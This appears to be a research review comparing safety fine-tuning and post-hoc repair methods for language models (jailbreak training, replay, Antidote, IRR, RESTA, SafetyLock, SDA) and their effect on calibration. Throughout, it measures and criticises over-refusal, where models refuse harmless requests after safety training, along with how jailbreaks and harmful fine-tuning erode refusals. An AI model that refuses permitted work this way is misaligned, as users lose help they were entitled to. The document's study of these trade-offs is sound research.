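The largest increases in over-refusal come from training on jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request, for instance as role-play, to get past a model's refusals. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 5,000 jailbreak prompts from the WildJailbreak collection and sampled 64 replies to each. Three judges marked each reply as harmful or not. Gupta and colleagues kept the 2,388 prompts that sometimes but not always produced a harmful reply, and paired each with one of the model's own safe replies.

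They trained one version of the model on the hardest half of these prompts (those that most often produced harmful replies) and another on a random half. They then repeated both runs with an equal number of harmless prompts mixed in. These used the same role-play and hypothetical framing as the jailbreaks, but the desired answers were helpful. They also trained a control version only on ordinary harmless prompts. The table gives the harmful-response rate on WildJailbreak, then refusal rates on two sets of harmless prompts framed like jailbreaks and one set of plain harmless prompts.

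| Training data | Harmful responses | Refusals, WildJailbreak look-alikes | Refusals, WildGuardMix look-alikes | Refusals, plain prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (aligned model) | 11.5 | 22.4 | 20.2 | 4.5 |
| Ordinary harmless prompts only | 12.8 | 32.4 | 28.4 | 4.7 |
| Hardest jailbreaks | 2.1 | 83.8 | 80.4 | 32.0 |
| Random jailbreaks | 3.1 | 78.6 | 74.3 | 35.7 |
| Hardest jailbreaks and harmless look-alikes | 5.1 | 49.0 | 51.2 | 14.3 |
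| Random jailbreaks and harmless look-alikes | 7.9 | 30.0 | 39.8 | 16.7 |

After training on jailbreaks alone, the model refused 74% to 84% of the harmless prompts that resembled attacks and about a third of those that didn't. The control model changed much less, so fine-tuning in general was not the main cause.

Adding harmless look-alikes cut the refusal rate on such prompts to between 30% and 51%, but the harmful-response rate rose from 2.1% to 5.1% with the hardest jailbreaks and from 3.1% to 7.9% with the random ones. On WildJailbreak, over-refusal fell by ten to twelve percentage points for each point added to the harmful-response rate. The mixed models still refused plain harmless prompts at least three times as often as the aligned model did.

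A smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, did worse, refusing 90% to 94% of the look-alikes after training on jailbreaks alone and 52% to 72% after mixed training.

In the mixed runs, the hardest jailbreaks gave better protection than the random ones but also caused more over-refusal. DataRx may have the same problem, because it also favours prompts that the model currently handles badly. Some of its effectiveness may come from examples that make the model refuse a wider range of requests.

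These results come from a more extreme setup than ordinary fine-tuning. Their training data included no task examples, so refusals made up half or nearly all of it, compared with about 1% in the main DataRx experiments. Gupta and colleagues measured neither task accuracy nor general capability. They argue that the harmless examples have to look like attacks, because ordinary ones don't show the model how to tell harmless requests from harmful ones. This is plausible, but they did not test a mixture of jailbreaks and ordinary harmless prompts, which would be closer to a customer's data.

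### Replay and the choice of baseline

Replay means bringing back a fixed set of earlier examples each time a model learns something new. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, used it while training Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on code completion, German summarization and science questions, one after another. To each task's 5,000 examples they added the same 500 safety examples, of which 350 were harmful requests with refusals and 150 were harmless look-alikes with helpful answers. The training objective was

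task loss + β × loss on the supplied answers + α × squared difference from the aligned model's scores

The second term trains the model to give the supplied answers, as ordinary mixing does. The third, called distillation, uses the same examples to keep the model's scores for each possible next token close to those of the aligned model, so it does not push the model to refuse more often than before. The table shows averages over three task orders.

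| Model and method | Harmful responses | Refusals on XSTest | Refusals on OR-Bench's hard subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, aligned | 52.1 | 4.8 | 13.0 |
| Mistral, plain fine-tuning | 69.6 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| Mistral, supplied answers | 1.0 | 28.0 | 66.4 |
| Mistral, distillation | 46.7 | 7.9 | 18.1 |
| Mistral, both | 7.1 | 17.3 | 60.5 |
| Llama, aligned | 5.8 | 4.8 | 72.4 |
| Llama, plain fine-tuning | 38.3 | 3.5 | 11.1 |
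| Llama, supplied answers | 1.2 | 24.9 | 77.2 |
| Llama, distillation | 4.9 | 4.5 | 74.9 |
| Llama, both | 1.4 | 10.5 | 72.3 |

Task scores barely reflect the increase in refusals of harmless requests. On code completion, Mistral scored 9.8 before fine-tuning, 54.1 after plain fine-tuning and 53.2 with replay of the supplied answers. Replay kept about 98% of the gain, but the model refused 66.4% of prompts in OR-Bench's hard subset, compared with 3.9% after plain fine-tuning. A researcher who measured only harmful responses and task accuracy would have missed this increase.

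Distillation kept over-refusal within about five points of the aligned model's level, but plain fine-tuning reduced it sharply for Llama. Llama's refusals on the hard subset fell from 72.4% to 11.1% with plain fine-tuning but stayed at 74.9% with distillation, a difference of 64 points. Part of the improvement from plain fine-tuning came from a general loss of caution, since harmful responses rose to 38.3%, so a developer could not have kept all of it safely. Still, a method that preserves the aligned model's behaviour also preserves its mistakes, which for Mistral include answering almost half of the harmful requests.

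The two over-refusal tests can also give different results. With both kinds of replay, Llama's refusals on the hard subset were almost the same as the aligned model's, but on XSTest they more than doubled. The aligned model already refused most of the hard prompts, which left little room for an increase.

More harmless examples helped here too, though less than in the jailbreak experiments. For Mistral with both kinds of replay, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado raised the harmless share of the 500 examples from 30% to 50%. Refusals on the hard subset fell by 11 points in one task order, while harmful responses rose by about 6 points; in another order, refusals fell by 15 points and harmful responses rose by about 1 point. Refusals on XSTest barely changed.

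### Changing the answers

Another approach is to rewrite the refusals. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, argue that a model learns stock refusals easily but can lose them just as easily, because it learns to give nearly the same reply to very different requests. Their method, NEST, has a language model explain why each request is harmful and respond accordingly, then uses these replies as the safety examples.

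After training on 9,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful instructions, an unaligned Llama-3-8B refused 9.6% of XSTest's harmless prompts with NEST, 9.2% with stock refusals and 8.0% with another model's unedited replies. The highest and lowest rates differ by only four prompts out of 250, so NEST's rewriting had no clear effect on over-refusal. It did make safety last longer. After training on 10,000 more harmless examples, the harmful-response rate on AdvBench was 60.6% with NEST, compared with 79.8% with stock refusals.

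NEST is therefore good evidence that longer, more specific refusals need not cause more over-refusal than stock ones. It is weaker evidence that safety examples do little harm, because Zhang and colleagues did not measure over-refusal in a model trained without them, or after the later fine-tuning. They measured usefulness by how closely the model's wording matched reference answers, and the scores differed little between the methods. They did not report task accuracy.

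FalseReject supplies rewritten answers for the opposite kind of example, prompts that look harmful but are safe. Each answer sets out the safe and unsafe readings of the request before helping with the safe one. Zhang and colleagues trained an unaligned Llama-3-8B on 12,000 general examples, with and without 1,300 FalseReject examples. Adding them raised the useful safety rate from 57.4% to 98.8% on FalseReject's own test and from 44.6% to 64.7% on OR-Bench's hard subset. The model remained at least as safe on four sets of harmful prompts, and its scores on MMLU and GSM8K did not fall. The smallest model tested, a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen, lost about two points on each benchmark.

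The gain on OR-Bench is a better guide than the gain on FalseReject's own test set, whose prompts come from the same process as its training prompts. The useful safety rate also favours the style of answer that the training teaches. It counts safe partial answers as successes on both harmful and harmless prompts, and refusals as successes on harmful ones. A model that gave a safe partial answer to every request would therefore score 100% on both, but its users would never get a complete answer.

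## What do pruning and added safety vectors cost after fine-tuning?

Safety repairs made after fine-tuning usually lower task accuracy by a few points, but some also make a model refuse many more harmless requests. The original tests of pruning methods measured little besides harmful responses and task accuracy. In a broader test of methods that add a safety vector, one of them, SafetyLock, cut the acceptance of harmless requests almost in half.

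### Antidote deletes weights

Antidote assumes that a model's harmful answers depend on a limited set of weights, which one can find and remove. Huang and colleagues run harmful questions with harmful answers through the fine-tuned model, 2,000 of them by default, and score every weight with a formula from research on model compression:

score of weight j = |wⱼ| × average size of the input that wⱼ multiplies

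Antidote scores each weight by multiplying its size by the average size of its input. A weight of 0.5 with an average input size of 4 scores 2, while a weight of 1 with an average input size of 1 scores 1. Antidote then sets the highest-scoring weights to zero and does no further training.

The score measures how much a weight contributes to harmful text, but not what else the weight does. A model needs to form sentences and put steps in order whether it is explaining how to make a bomb or how to bake bread. Many weights that score highly on harmful text therefore probably matter for all text.

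The Antidote experiments suggest that this overlap is large. Huang and colleagues found an average harmful-response rate of 67.4% when they scored the weights on harmful data and 68.5% when they used harmless task data. In another test, the rate was 69.3% with 1,000 harmful examples and 72.1% when they used no examples and deleted the largest weights. Plain fine-tuning gave rates of 78% to 79% in the main experiments, so most of Antidote's effect seems to come from deleting important weights of any kind.

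Deleting more weights makes the model safer at first, but the loss of accuracy soon grows much faster than the gain in safety. These results are for SST2, where plain fine-tuning gave a harmful-response rate of 79.40% and an accuracy of 95.18%:

| Share of weights deleted | Harmful-response rate | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73.60 | 94.95 |
| 5% | 68.70 | 94.50 |
| 10% | 64.60 | 93.35 |
| 15% | 58.90 | 91.06 |
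| 25% | 57.00 | 80.05 |

Raising the pruning ratio from 15% to 25% lowered the harmful-response rate by less than two percentage points but cut accuracy by eleven, even on a task as easy as labelling film reviews. The results at 10% are identical to the paper's main SST2 result, although Huang and colleagues give 20% as their default.

Antidote lowers accuracy on GSM8K by more than the paper's text suggests. Huang and colleagues describe an average drop of 0.38% across five learning rates as marginal, but the accuracies in their table average 17.3% for plain fine-tuning and 13.9% for Antidote, a drop of 3.5 points. When they varied the length of training instead, accuracy averaged 24.0% for plain fine-tuning and 16.2% for Antidote, so the Antidote models solved about a third fewer problems.

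### IRR deletes weight changes

When Antidote zeroes a weight, it also removes whatever that weight contributed before fine-tuning. IRR, introduced in *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2024), deletes only the change that fine-tuning made to a weight, which returns the weight to its value in the aligned model.

The first step in finding the changes that endanger safety is to train a copy of the aligned model on 1,000 harmful questions with harmful answers. Subtracting the copy's weights from the aligned model's gives a safety vector, δ_safe, with one number for each weight.

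The candidates for deletion are the fine-tuning changes that moved a weight in the opposite direction to its entry in this vector. For example, if the entry is +0.02, a change of −0.01 is a candidate.

IRR then ranks the candidates by how strongly each weight affects refusals, measured by the average squared gradient of log p(refusal | harmful request). This score is large when a small change in the weight would make refusals noticeably more or less likely. IRR deletes the changes to the highest-ranked weights.

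Some of these changes will have helped with the task, so IRR adjusts the remaining weights to compensate. When it deletes a change dᵢ, it adds

−(dᵢ / [H⁻¹]ᵢᵢ) × (column i of H⁻¹)

where H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the task loss curves as pairs of weights change together. Suppose two weights receive nearly identical inputs, and fine-tuning raised one by 0.3 and the other by 0.2. If IRR deletes the first change, it can raise the second to about 0.5 and leave the output almost the same. The less similar the inputs are, the less one weight can make up for another.

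Wu and colleagues fully fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on mathematics, programming and Chinese instructions. They tested programming with HumanEval, a set of short coding problems, and Chinese with a translated version of MMLU. Each cell in the table gives task accuracy, then the average harmful-response rate on three sets of harmful requests. RESTA, one of the methods in the table, adds a safety vector to all the weights.

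| Method | Mathematics | Programming | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 43.06 / 19.88 | 19.02 / 30.01 | 36.85 / 9.95 |
| RESTA | 41.93 / 0.74 | 14.88 / 1.24 | 33.03 / 1.17 |
| IRR | 42.91 / 0.44 | 18.96 / 1.04 | 37.08 / 1.17 |

IRR removed nearly all the harmful responses with almost no loss of task accuracy. It also resisted jailbreaks much better than plain fine-tuning, raising the mathematics model's share of harmless replies from 35% to 80%. A fifth of Antidote's training data was harmful, while IRR's main tests used harmless data, so Antidote's results, which look far worse, are not comparable with IRR's.

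Most of IRR's advantage comes from how it chooses which changes to delete. When Wu and colleagues deleted changes at random, or ignored whether a change opposed the safety vector, the model lost much more accuracy for the same level of safety. Leaving out the compensation step made a smaller difference.

Safe LoRA, which is less selective in what it removes, lowered mathematics accuracy to 22.61% and programming accuracy to 11.89% in the same experiments. The same Llama-2 model scored 22.74% and 11.59% on these tests before any fine-tuning in the RESTA experiments, so Safe LoRA seems to have undone the fine-tuning almost completely.

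The main experiments on IRR, like those on Antidote, do not measure over-refusal or calibration, and they barely test general capability. The Chinese exam covers many subjects, but only in a language that Wu and colleagues had just trained the model to use. Antidote deletes weights that matter for many kinds of text, so the main worry is damage to abilities that the task doesn't require. IRR returns weights to their aligned values, which could make the model again refuse harmless requests that it had learned to answer during fine-tuning.

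### RESTA adds a vector to the weights

RESTA starts from the same kind of safety vector as IRR, but adds it to the fine-tuned model instead of using it to select changes:

θ_repaired = θ_fine-tuned + γ × δ_safe

Bhardwaj and colleagues set the strength γ to 0.5. They reason that a fine-tuned model is an ideal model, with the new skill and its safety intact, minus some amount λ of the safety vector. After the repair, the model therefore equals

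θ_ideal − (λ − γ) × δ_safe

If γ is smaller than λ, some of the safety damage remains. If γ is larger, the model overshoots the ideal model in the safe direction and may refuse too much. Since λ varies between models and nobody can observe it directly, a fixed γ will be too weak for some and too strong for others.

Bhardwaj and colleagues call RESTA a "no-cost" solution, mainly because it only requires adding a safety vector, with no new safety training. They also describe the performance trade-off as little to none. On their set of 550 harmful questions, the average harmful-response rate fell from 33.6% to 13.2% for LoRA models and from 22.2% to 4.7% for fully fine-tuned ones. They report average relative losses in task performance of 2.41% for LoRA models and 0.47% for fully fine-tuned ones, or about 0.8 and 0.1 percentage points.

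The LoRA loss looks larger when compared with the gain from fine-tuning. On HumanEval, the model scored 11.59% before fine-tuning, 15.85% after it and 14.63% with RESTA, so RESTA kept 71% of the gain, though the loss is only two of the test's 164 problems. Averaged over all five tasks, RESTA kept about 80% of the gain from LoRA fine-tuning.

When Wu and colleagues tested RESTA on fully fine-tuned models, accuracy fell by 4.1 points on programming and 3.8 points on Chinese. In the original experiments by Bhardwaj and colleagues, it fell by 0.6 points on programming and did not fall on Chinese. The Chinese results may differ partly because Bhardwaj and colleagues used XCOPA, in which a model only has to pick the more likely of two causes or effects. Wu and colleagues also built their safety vector from 1,000 harmful examples instead of 100, which may have strengthened its effect. They were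 promoting a competing method, but when they varied RESTA's strength, accuracy on both tasks declined as the models became safer.

### SafetyLock and SDA strengthen a signal

SafetyLock changes the model's internal signals while it generates a reply. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Locking Down the Finetuned LLMs Safety*, start with the aligned model and record the output of each attention head, a component that gathers information from earlier tokens, for pairs of safe and unsafe replies. For every head they train a simple classifier to tell the two kinds of reply apart. They keep the heads whose classifiers are most accurate, 24 of the 1,024 in Llama-3-8B, and compute a direction for each:

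θ = average output for safe replies − average output for unsafe replies

SafetyLock adds α × σ × θ to the head's output at every token, where θ is the safety direction, σ reflects how much the output normally varies in that direction, and α sets the strength. This amount is fixed, so an engineer can also build it into the model's bias terms, which are constants that each layer adds. Zhu and colleagues found that fine-tuning hardly changed these directions, so a developer can compute them once and apply them to every model fine-tuned from the same aligned model.

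After fine-tuning on Alpaca, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave replies with the highest harmfulness grade to 54.24% of 330 requests. Zhu and colleagues report 0.03% with SafetyLock, although one reply in 330 would be 0.3%. They also tested for needless refusals on 500 Alpaca prompts. The model answered 98.1% normally with SafetyLock and 99.4% without it, but these prompts are mostly everyday instructions that few models would refuse. On AddSub, a set of simple arithmetic problems, the model with SafetyLock scored 85.57%, less than a point below the original model.

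The Safety Direction Adapter (SDA) is a permanent change to the weights, like RESTA. Chansu Han and Takeshi Takahashi, of Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology, describe it in *Safety Direction Adapter*. They give the aligned model harmful and harmless prompts and record each layer's internal state at the end of the prompt. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, is the layer's safety direction v. They then change selected weight matrices in that layer by

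ΔW = λ × v(vᵀW)

For an input x, SDA multiplies the matrix's output in the direction v, vᵀWx, by 1 + λ. This amplifies whatever safety signal the layer already produces, by 20% for small models, where λ is 0.2. SafetyLock instead adds the same amount for every request.

A simplified example shows how both methods can cause over-refusal. Suppose a model refuses when its refusal signal reaches 10. An ordinary request produces a signal of 2, a harmless request that looks alarming produces 8, and a harmful request that the model used to refuse now produces only 9.

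| Request | Before repair | Adding 3 | Multiplying by 1.2 | Multiplying by 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 5 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Harmless but alarming | 8 | 11 | 9.6 | 11.2 |
| Harmful | 9 | 12 | 10.8 | 12.6 |

With an addition of 3 or a multiplier of 1.4, the model refuses the harmless request along with the harmful one, and a test of ordinary requests would not reveal this. A milder setting avoids the problem here, but neither method changes which request produces the stronger signal. If a harmless request produces a stronger signal than a harmful one, no setting can make the model refuse only the harmful one.

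### An audit with four scores

Han and Takahashi compared SafetyLock, RESTA and SDA on eight versions of Llama-3.2-1B from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Some had been trained for tasks such as writing code, calling software functions and assessing cyber threats. One had been altered to remove refusals. Another was the raw model from before Meta's instruction and safety training, so it is not a fine-tuned version of the aligned model.

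The audit combines its 15 benchmarks into four scores from 0 to 100, where higher is better. The first two measure how well a model resists general misuse and cyber misuse. The third is the share of harmless but alarming-sounding requests the model accepts, and the fourth is its accuracy on MMLU and BIG-bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The table gives averages over the eight models, with the change from the unrepaired models in brackets.

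| Score | Aligned model | No repair | SafetyLock | RESTA | SDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 55.8 | 50.9 | 56.6 (+5.8) | 56.7 (+5.9) | 59.3 (+8.5) |
| Cyber misuse | 61.0 | 56.1 | 60.7 (+4.6) | 58.4 (+2.2) | 59.1 (+2.9) |
| Acceptance of harmless requests | 27.4 | 30.0 | 16.2 (−13.8) | 31.6 (+1.6) | 27.9 (−2.1) |
| General capability | 16.9 | 7.3 | 1.1 (−6.2) | 6.8 (−0.5) | 7.3 (0.0) |
| Mean | 40.2 | 36.1 | 33.6 (−2.4) | 38.4 (+2.3) | 38.4 (+2.3) |

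SafetyLock made the models refuse nearly half of the harmless requests they had previously accepted. The original test with Alpaca prompts could not have revealed this problem. RESTA improved safety by about the same amount without it.

The comparison is not entirely fair to SafetyLock. Han and Takahashi used one fixed strength for each rival method (α = 6 for SafetyLock and γ = 0.5 for RESTA) without adjusting it for these models. A weaker setting might have let more harmless requests through, with some loss of safety. These models may also be too small for SafetyLock to work well, since the smallest model in its main experiments had 8 billion parameters.

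SDA also had an advantage, because its developers ran the audit and derived its directions from other prompts in the same benchmarks, while SafetyLock and RESTA used data that their own developers had released.

The general capability scores are too low to show much of a loss. A model that guessed on MMLU and got every BIG-bench Hard question wrong would score about 12.5, but the unrepaired models averaged 7.3, so they must often have failed to give a usable answer. Han and Takahashi acknowledge that this is a weak test of side effects for models of this size. SDA's unchanged score is therefore poor evidence that it preserves knowledge and reasoning. SafetyLock's drop to 1.1 does show the models became even less able to give correct answers.

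Disagreement among the judges is a more serious problem. Three language models labelled each reply, for example as a refusal or an acceptance, and the majority label was used. On about 276,000 replies from models repaired with SDA, all three agreed only 22.4% of the time, which is less than the 25% of the time that three coin tosses would all match.

SDA's safety gain on the Llama models depends heavily on the judge. Han and Takahashi recalculated it with each judge alone, leaving out a few models whose majority scores had shifted, and got +12.1 points with one judge and −0.1 with each of the other two. They did this for four groups of models, which gives twelve combinations of judge and group. Acceptance of harmless requests fell in ten of them, while safety rose in only seven. So there is somewhat better evidence that SDA causes over-refusal than that it improves safety, although the fall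 in acceptance was often small.

They did not report the same check for SafetyLock and RESTA. SafetyLock's 13.8-point loss is larger than any change in acceptance that a single judge found for SDA, so it is less likely to be an artefact of the labels. RESTA's 1.6-point gain could easily be such an artefact.

### How an average hides costs

RESTA and SDA have the same mean score, but SDA's models were 2.6 points safer and accepted 3.7 points fewer harmless requests. A company that runs a customer support assistant might prefer RESTA, while one mainly worried about misuse might choose SDA.

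A mean can also conceal far larger losses. Han and Takahashi tested several ways of finding and applying a safety direction, including an established one that uses a single direction for the whole model and sets λ to 1, which doubles the signal. They applied it to four fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-1.7B:

| Score | No repair | Single direction | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 64.7 | 77.0 | +12.2 |
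| Cyber misuse | 60.1 | 86.8 | +26.8 |
| Acceptance of harmless requests | 26.3 | 4.6 | −21.8 |
| General capability | 22.0 | 9.2 | −12.8 |
| Mean | 43.3 | 44.4 | +1.1 |

The repaired models refused more than 95% of the harmless requests and lost over half of their correct answers, yet their mean score rose because two large gains outweighed two large losses. Averaging only the first two scores gives an improvement of 19.5 points.

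Refusing requests raises the mean because half of it measures resistance to misuse. A model that refused every request would score 100 on each of the first two measures and 0 on the others, for a mean of 50. That is almost ten points above the aligned Llama model's mean and one point below the aligned Qwen model's 51.0.

The version of SDA that Han and Takahashi recommend, with a separate direction for each layer and λ at 0.2, did much less damage to the same Qwen models. Safety rose by 3.5 points, resistance to cyber misuse by 9.0 and general capability by 0.7, while acceptance fell by 1.9. The mean gain was 2.8 points, so in this case the better repair also had the higher mean.

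Averaging over models also hides differences between them. SDA raised the mean score of the eight Llama models by 2.3 points, but individual changes ranged from −2.0 for a code model to +6.5 for one trained on safety data. The raw model gained 6.1 points, and without it the average gain would be about 1.8. The three models that got worse were the code model, a cybersecurity model and Vikhr, a general instruction model. Vikhr's safety rose by only half a point, while its acceptance rate for harmless requests fell by 4.8 points.

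### Larger models

Han and Takahashi also applied SDA to four fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and four of Qwen3.5-27B. They doubled its strength, λ, to 0.4. These models answer many more of the knowledge and reasoning questions correctly, so a loss of general capability is easier to detect.

| Score | Llama-3.1-8B, no repair | With SDA | Qwen3.5-27B, no repair | With SDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
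| Safety | 66.0 | 67.2 (+1.3) | 52.7 | 58.3 (+5.6) |
| Cyber misuse | 66.6 | 70.5 (+3.9) | 66.6 | 69.6 (+3.1) |
| Acceptance of harmless requests | 31.3 | 26.9 (−4.4) | 41.1 | 33.5 (−7.6) |
| General capability | 23.1 | 24.7 (+1.6) | 43.0 | 40.5 (−2.5) |
| Mean | 46.7 | 47.3 (+0.6) | 50.8 | 50.5 (−0.4) |

SDA made the 27-billion-parameter models' replies safer but caused enough over-refusal and loss of capability to lower the mean. The models accepted almost a fifth fewer harmless requests than before. The size of this loss is uncertain, because the three judges' results ranged from a fall of 10.8 points to a rise of 0.5.

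It is also unclear whether model size or the stronger setting made the losses larger, since Han and Takahashi changed both. One of the four Qwen models could take only part of the patch, because some of its layers had different dimensions. Han and Takahashi did not test SafetyLock or RESTA at either size, so the ranking of the three methods applies only to the 1-billion-parameter Llama models.

Some of SDA's over-refusal may come from the harmless prompts used to find its directions. These prompts came from the over-refusal and capability benchmarks. Han and Takahashi suspected that subtracting the prompts' average pushed the models away from answering such prompts, so they used ordinary Alpaca instructions instead. With Vikhr, acceptance then rose by 1.2 points instead of falling by 4.8, and safety improved slightly more than before. With a Qwen model trained on harmful data, acceptance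 rose by 4.5 points instead of falling by 4.2, but the safety gain shrank from 4.6 points to 1.6. They tried this on only these two models, which they had chosen because the original patch worked badly on them.

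## Do these methods leave a model's confidence calibrated?

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of calibration after applying a safety-preserving method, so the effect is unknown. Related experiments show that calibration can get much worse while accuracy stays the same, so the usual task scores cannot show whether a method preserves calibration. The experiments also give reasons to expect calibration to worsen in some cases and improve in others.

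### Expected calibration error

To calculate expected calibration error (ECE), a researcher sorts a model's answers into bins by confidence, usually ten bins of equal width, and compares confidence with accuracy in each one:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accuracy in bin m − average confidence in bin m|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m and N is the total number of answers. An ECE of zero means confidence matches accuracy in every bin.

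Suppose models A and B give identical answers to 100 questions and get 70 right, but with different confidence:

| Questions | Right answers | Confidence of A | Confidence of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 easier ones | 45 (90%) | 90% | 98% |
| 50 harder ones | 25 (50%) | 50% | 90% |

Model A has an ECE of 0, and Model B has an ECE of 0.24 (0.5 × 0.08 + 0.5 × 0.40). A user who checks every answer with less than 80% confidence will check 50 of A's answers and find 25 of its 30 errors. The same user will check none of B's answers and miss all 30 of its errors.

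A low ECE does not guarantee that confidence helps tell right answers from wrong ones. A model that gave 70% confidence to all 100 answers would also have an ECE of zero, but its confidence would not help anyone find the errors. Researchers measure how well confidence separates the two with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. AUROC is 0.74 for both A and B, and 0.5 for the model that always gives 70%. Since B ranks its answers as well as A does, simply changing 98% to 90% and 90% to 50% would fully correct its calibration.

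Fine-tuning can improve a model's AUROC while worsening its ECE. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *EPICAR*, trained Qwen-3-4B on its own correct solutions to mathematics problems. Accuracy rose from 40.7% to 43.2% and AUROC from 0.68 to 0.77, but ECE nearly tripled, from 0.093 to 0.273. The same training slightly lowered ECE for the 8-billion-parameter version, so results from one model may not hold even for another in the same family.

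### What counts as confidence

The most common measure of a model's confidence is the probability it assigns to its answer. For a multiple-choice question, a researcher compares the probabilities of the option letters and takes the highest as the model's confidence. Another measure is stated confidence, where the model includes a number in its response, such as "I am 80% sure". Yeom and colleagues used a method in between. They asked the model whether its answer was correct and calculated the probability of "yes" relative to "no". Users of a chat assistant normally see only stated confidence, while an engineer who runs the model can use any of the three.

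The choice of measure can change the conclusion. *Does Alignment Tuning Really Break LLMs' Internal Confidence?* (2024) reports that alignment lowered expected calibration error for some combinations of model and task. With a stricter calibration measure, and with confidence taken from the model's choice among the options, alignment made calibration worse in every combination.

Over-refusal can also distort measured calibration. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of stated confidence on four-option questions, assigns 25% confidence to any reply that contains no valid answer. Suppose a model is 90% confident in all its answers and gets 60% right, for an ECE of 0.30. If it then refused half the questions, and the refusals counted as wrong answers with 25% confidence, its ECE would fall to 0.275, making it look slightly better calibrated even though it had become less useful.

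Some papers use "calibration" to refer to a model's refusals rather than its confidence. *VSCBench* (2025) defines safety calibration as the balance between answering dangerous requests and refusing safe ones, and *RISA* (2026) uses "refusal calibration" for adjusting when a model refuses. A model could refuse every dangerous request, answer every safe one, and still be 95% confident in answers that are right half the time.

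### The missing measurement

The evaluation in *Safety Direction Adapter* already includes 1,000 MMLU questions, so recording the probabilities each model gave the four answer options would have been enough to roughly estimate its expected calibration error (ECE).

*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) comes closest to addressing calibration. It proposes protecting safety by limiting how much fine-tuning can change a model's confidence in safety tokens, the words that begin or sustain a refusal. When researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K problems mixed with harmful examples, its confidence in these tokens fell along with its safety. But this is confidence that a refusal should come next, which is not directly related to whether the model's factual answers are right.

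Refusal scores also cannot replace a measurement of calibration. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) describes models trained to decline questions they could not answer. One form of this training gave the best refusal performance but increased over-refusal, and the best-calibrated models were not the ones that refused best. This training targeted questions the models could not answer rather than harmful requests, so the result is only loosely relevant to safety-preserving methods.

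### How instruction tuning affects confidence

The training that produces aligned models provides the clearest evidence that measuring accuracy is no substitute for measuring calibration. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, compared pretrained models with their released instruction-tuned versions. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro barely changed, from 43.6% to 43.1%, but its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.06 to 0.45. In six other Qwen and Gemma models, accuracy rose or fell by at most three points, while ECE rose from 0.07 or less to between 0.33 and 0.66.

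The models had become far too confident. On GPQA, which consists of graduate-level science questions, their average confidence rose from around 40% to over 90%, but their accuracy did not improve to match. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports similar overconfidence on factual questions, where Mistral-Nemo-12B's expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.017 to 0.264.

Hu and colleagues then mixed the two sets of weights. In the simplest version, the merged model is

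θ_merged = (1 − λ) × θ_pretrained + λ × θ_aligned

so λ = 0 gives the pretrained model and λ = 1 the aligned one. Their main results come from a variant that follows an arc between the two models instead of a straight line, but both variants gave similar results. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B. Besides IFEval's checkable instructions, the tests include MATH, a set of difficult competition problems, and ToxiGen, where a higher score means less toxic text.

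| λ | MMLU-Pro accuracy | MMLU-Pro ECE | IFEval | MATH | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pretrained) | 43.6 | 0.063 | 29.4 | 22.6 | 60.3 |
| 0.5 | 45.5 | 0.148 | 51.4 | 28.7 | 58.5 |
| 0.9 | 45.0 | 0.277 | 56.8 | 35.8 | 58.1 |
| 1 (aligned) | 43.1 | 0.451 | 71.4 | 49.0 | 82.8 |

Moving a tenth of the way back toward the pretrained model reduced calibration error by more than a third and raised MMLU-Pro accuracy by two points. It also lowered scores by almost 15 points on IFEval, 13 on MATH and 25 on ToxiGen. Every merged Qwen model scored 1.0 to 2.5 points below the pretrained one on ToxiGen. This does not quite support Hu and colleagues' argument that merging adds no new danger because no merged model is less safe than the pretrained one, which anyone can already download. Scores for hazardous knowledge changed little, and Hu and colleagues did not test refusals of harmful requests.

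The contrast is even sharper for Llama-3.1-8B. The aligned model and the merged model at λ = 0.9 had the same MMLU-Pro accuracy, 37.72%, but their ECEs were 0.191 and 0.064, respectively.

These results call for caution because Qwen's ToxiGen score falls by 25 points in the first tenth of the path and then hardly moves. Hu and colleagues may have prompted the merged models in a different format, though they don't mention this. Format affects calibration. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), instruction tuning raised ECE by 13.1% on average, and adding the chat template, the standard markers around each turn of a conversation, raised it by another 2.7%. A change of format could therefore explain some of the improvement at λ = 0.9, but probably not most of it, because ECE continues to fall steadily at lower values of λ.

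These experiments also do not isolate the effect of safety training. Instruction tuning trains a model to hold a conversation, follow instructions and format its answers, as well as to refuse harmful requests, and any of these could have inflated its confidence.

### Pruned attention layers

Pruning is closer to what some repairs do to a fine-tuned model. In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) removed up to 16 attention layers, one at a time, from five Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, starting with the layers that changed their input least. They measured accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) on eight question sets.

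Removing up to eight layers usually lowered accuracy by less than six points. Llama-3 8B, for example, fell from 81.5% to 80.6% on the easier ARC science questions. Calibration generally got worse for Llama and Mistral as more layers were removed, but its changes did not match the changes in accuracy. On TweetEval, a benchmark for classifying the sentiment of tweets, Llama-3's calibration error fluctuated much more than its accuracy did. Tropeano and colleagues suggest that pruning slightly shifts the model's internal scores, which changes its confidence in an answer long before it changes the answer.

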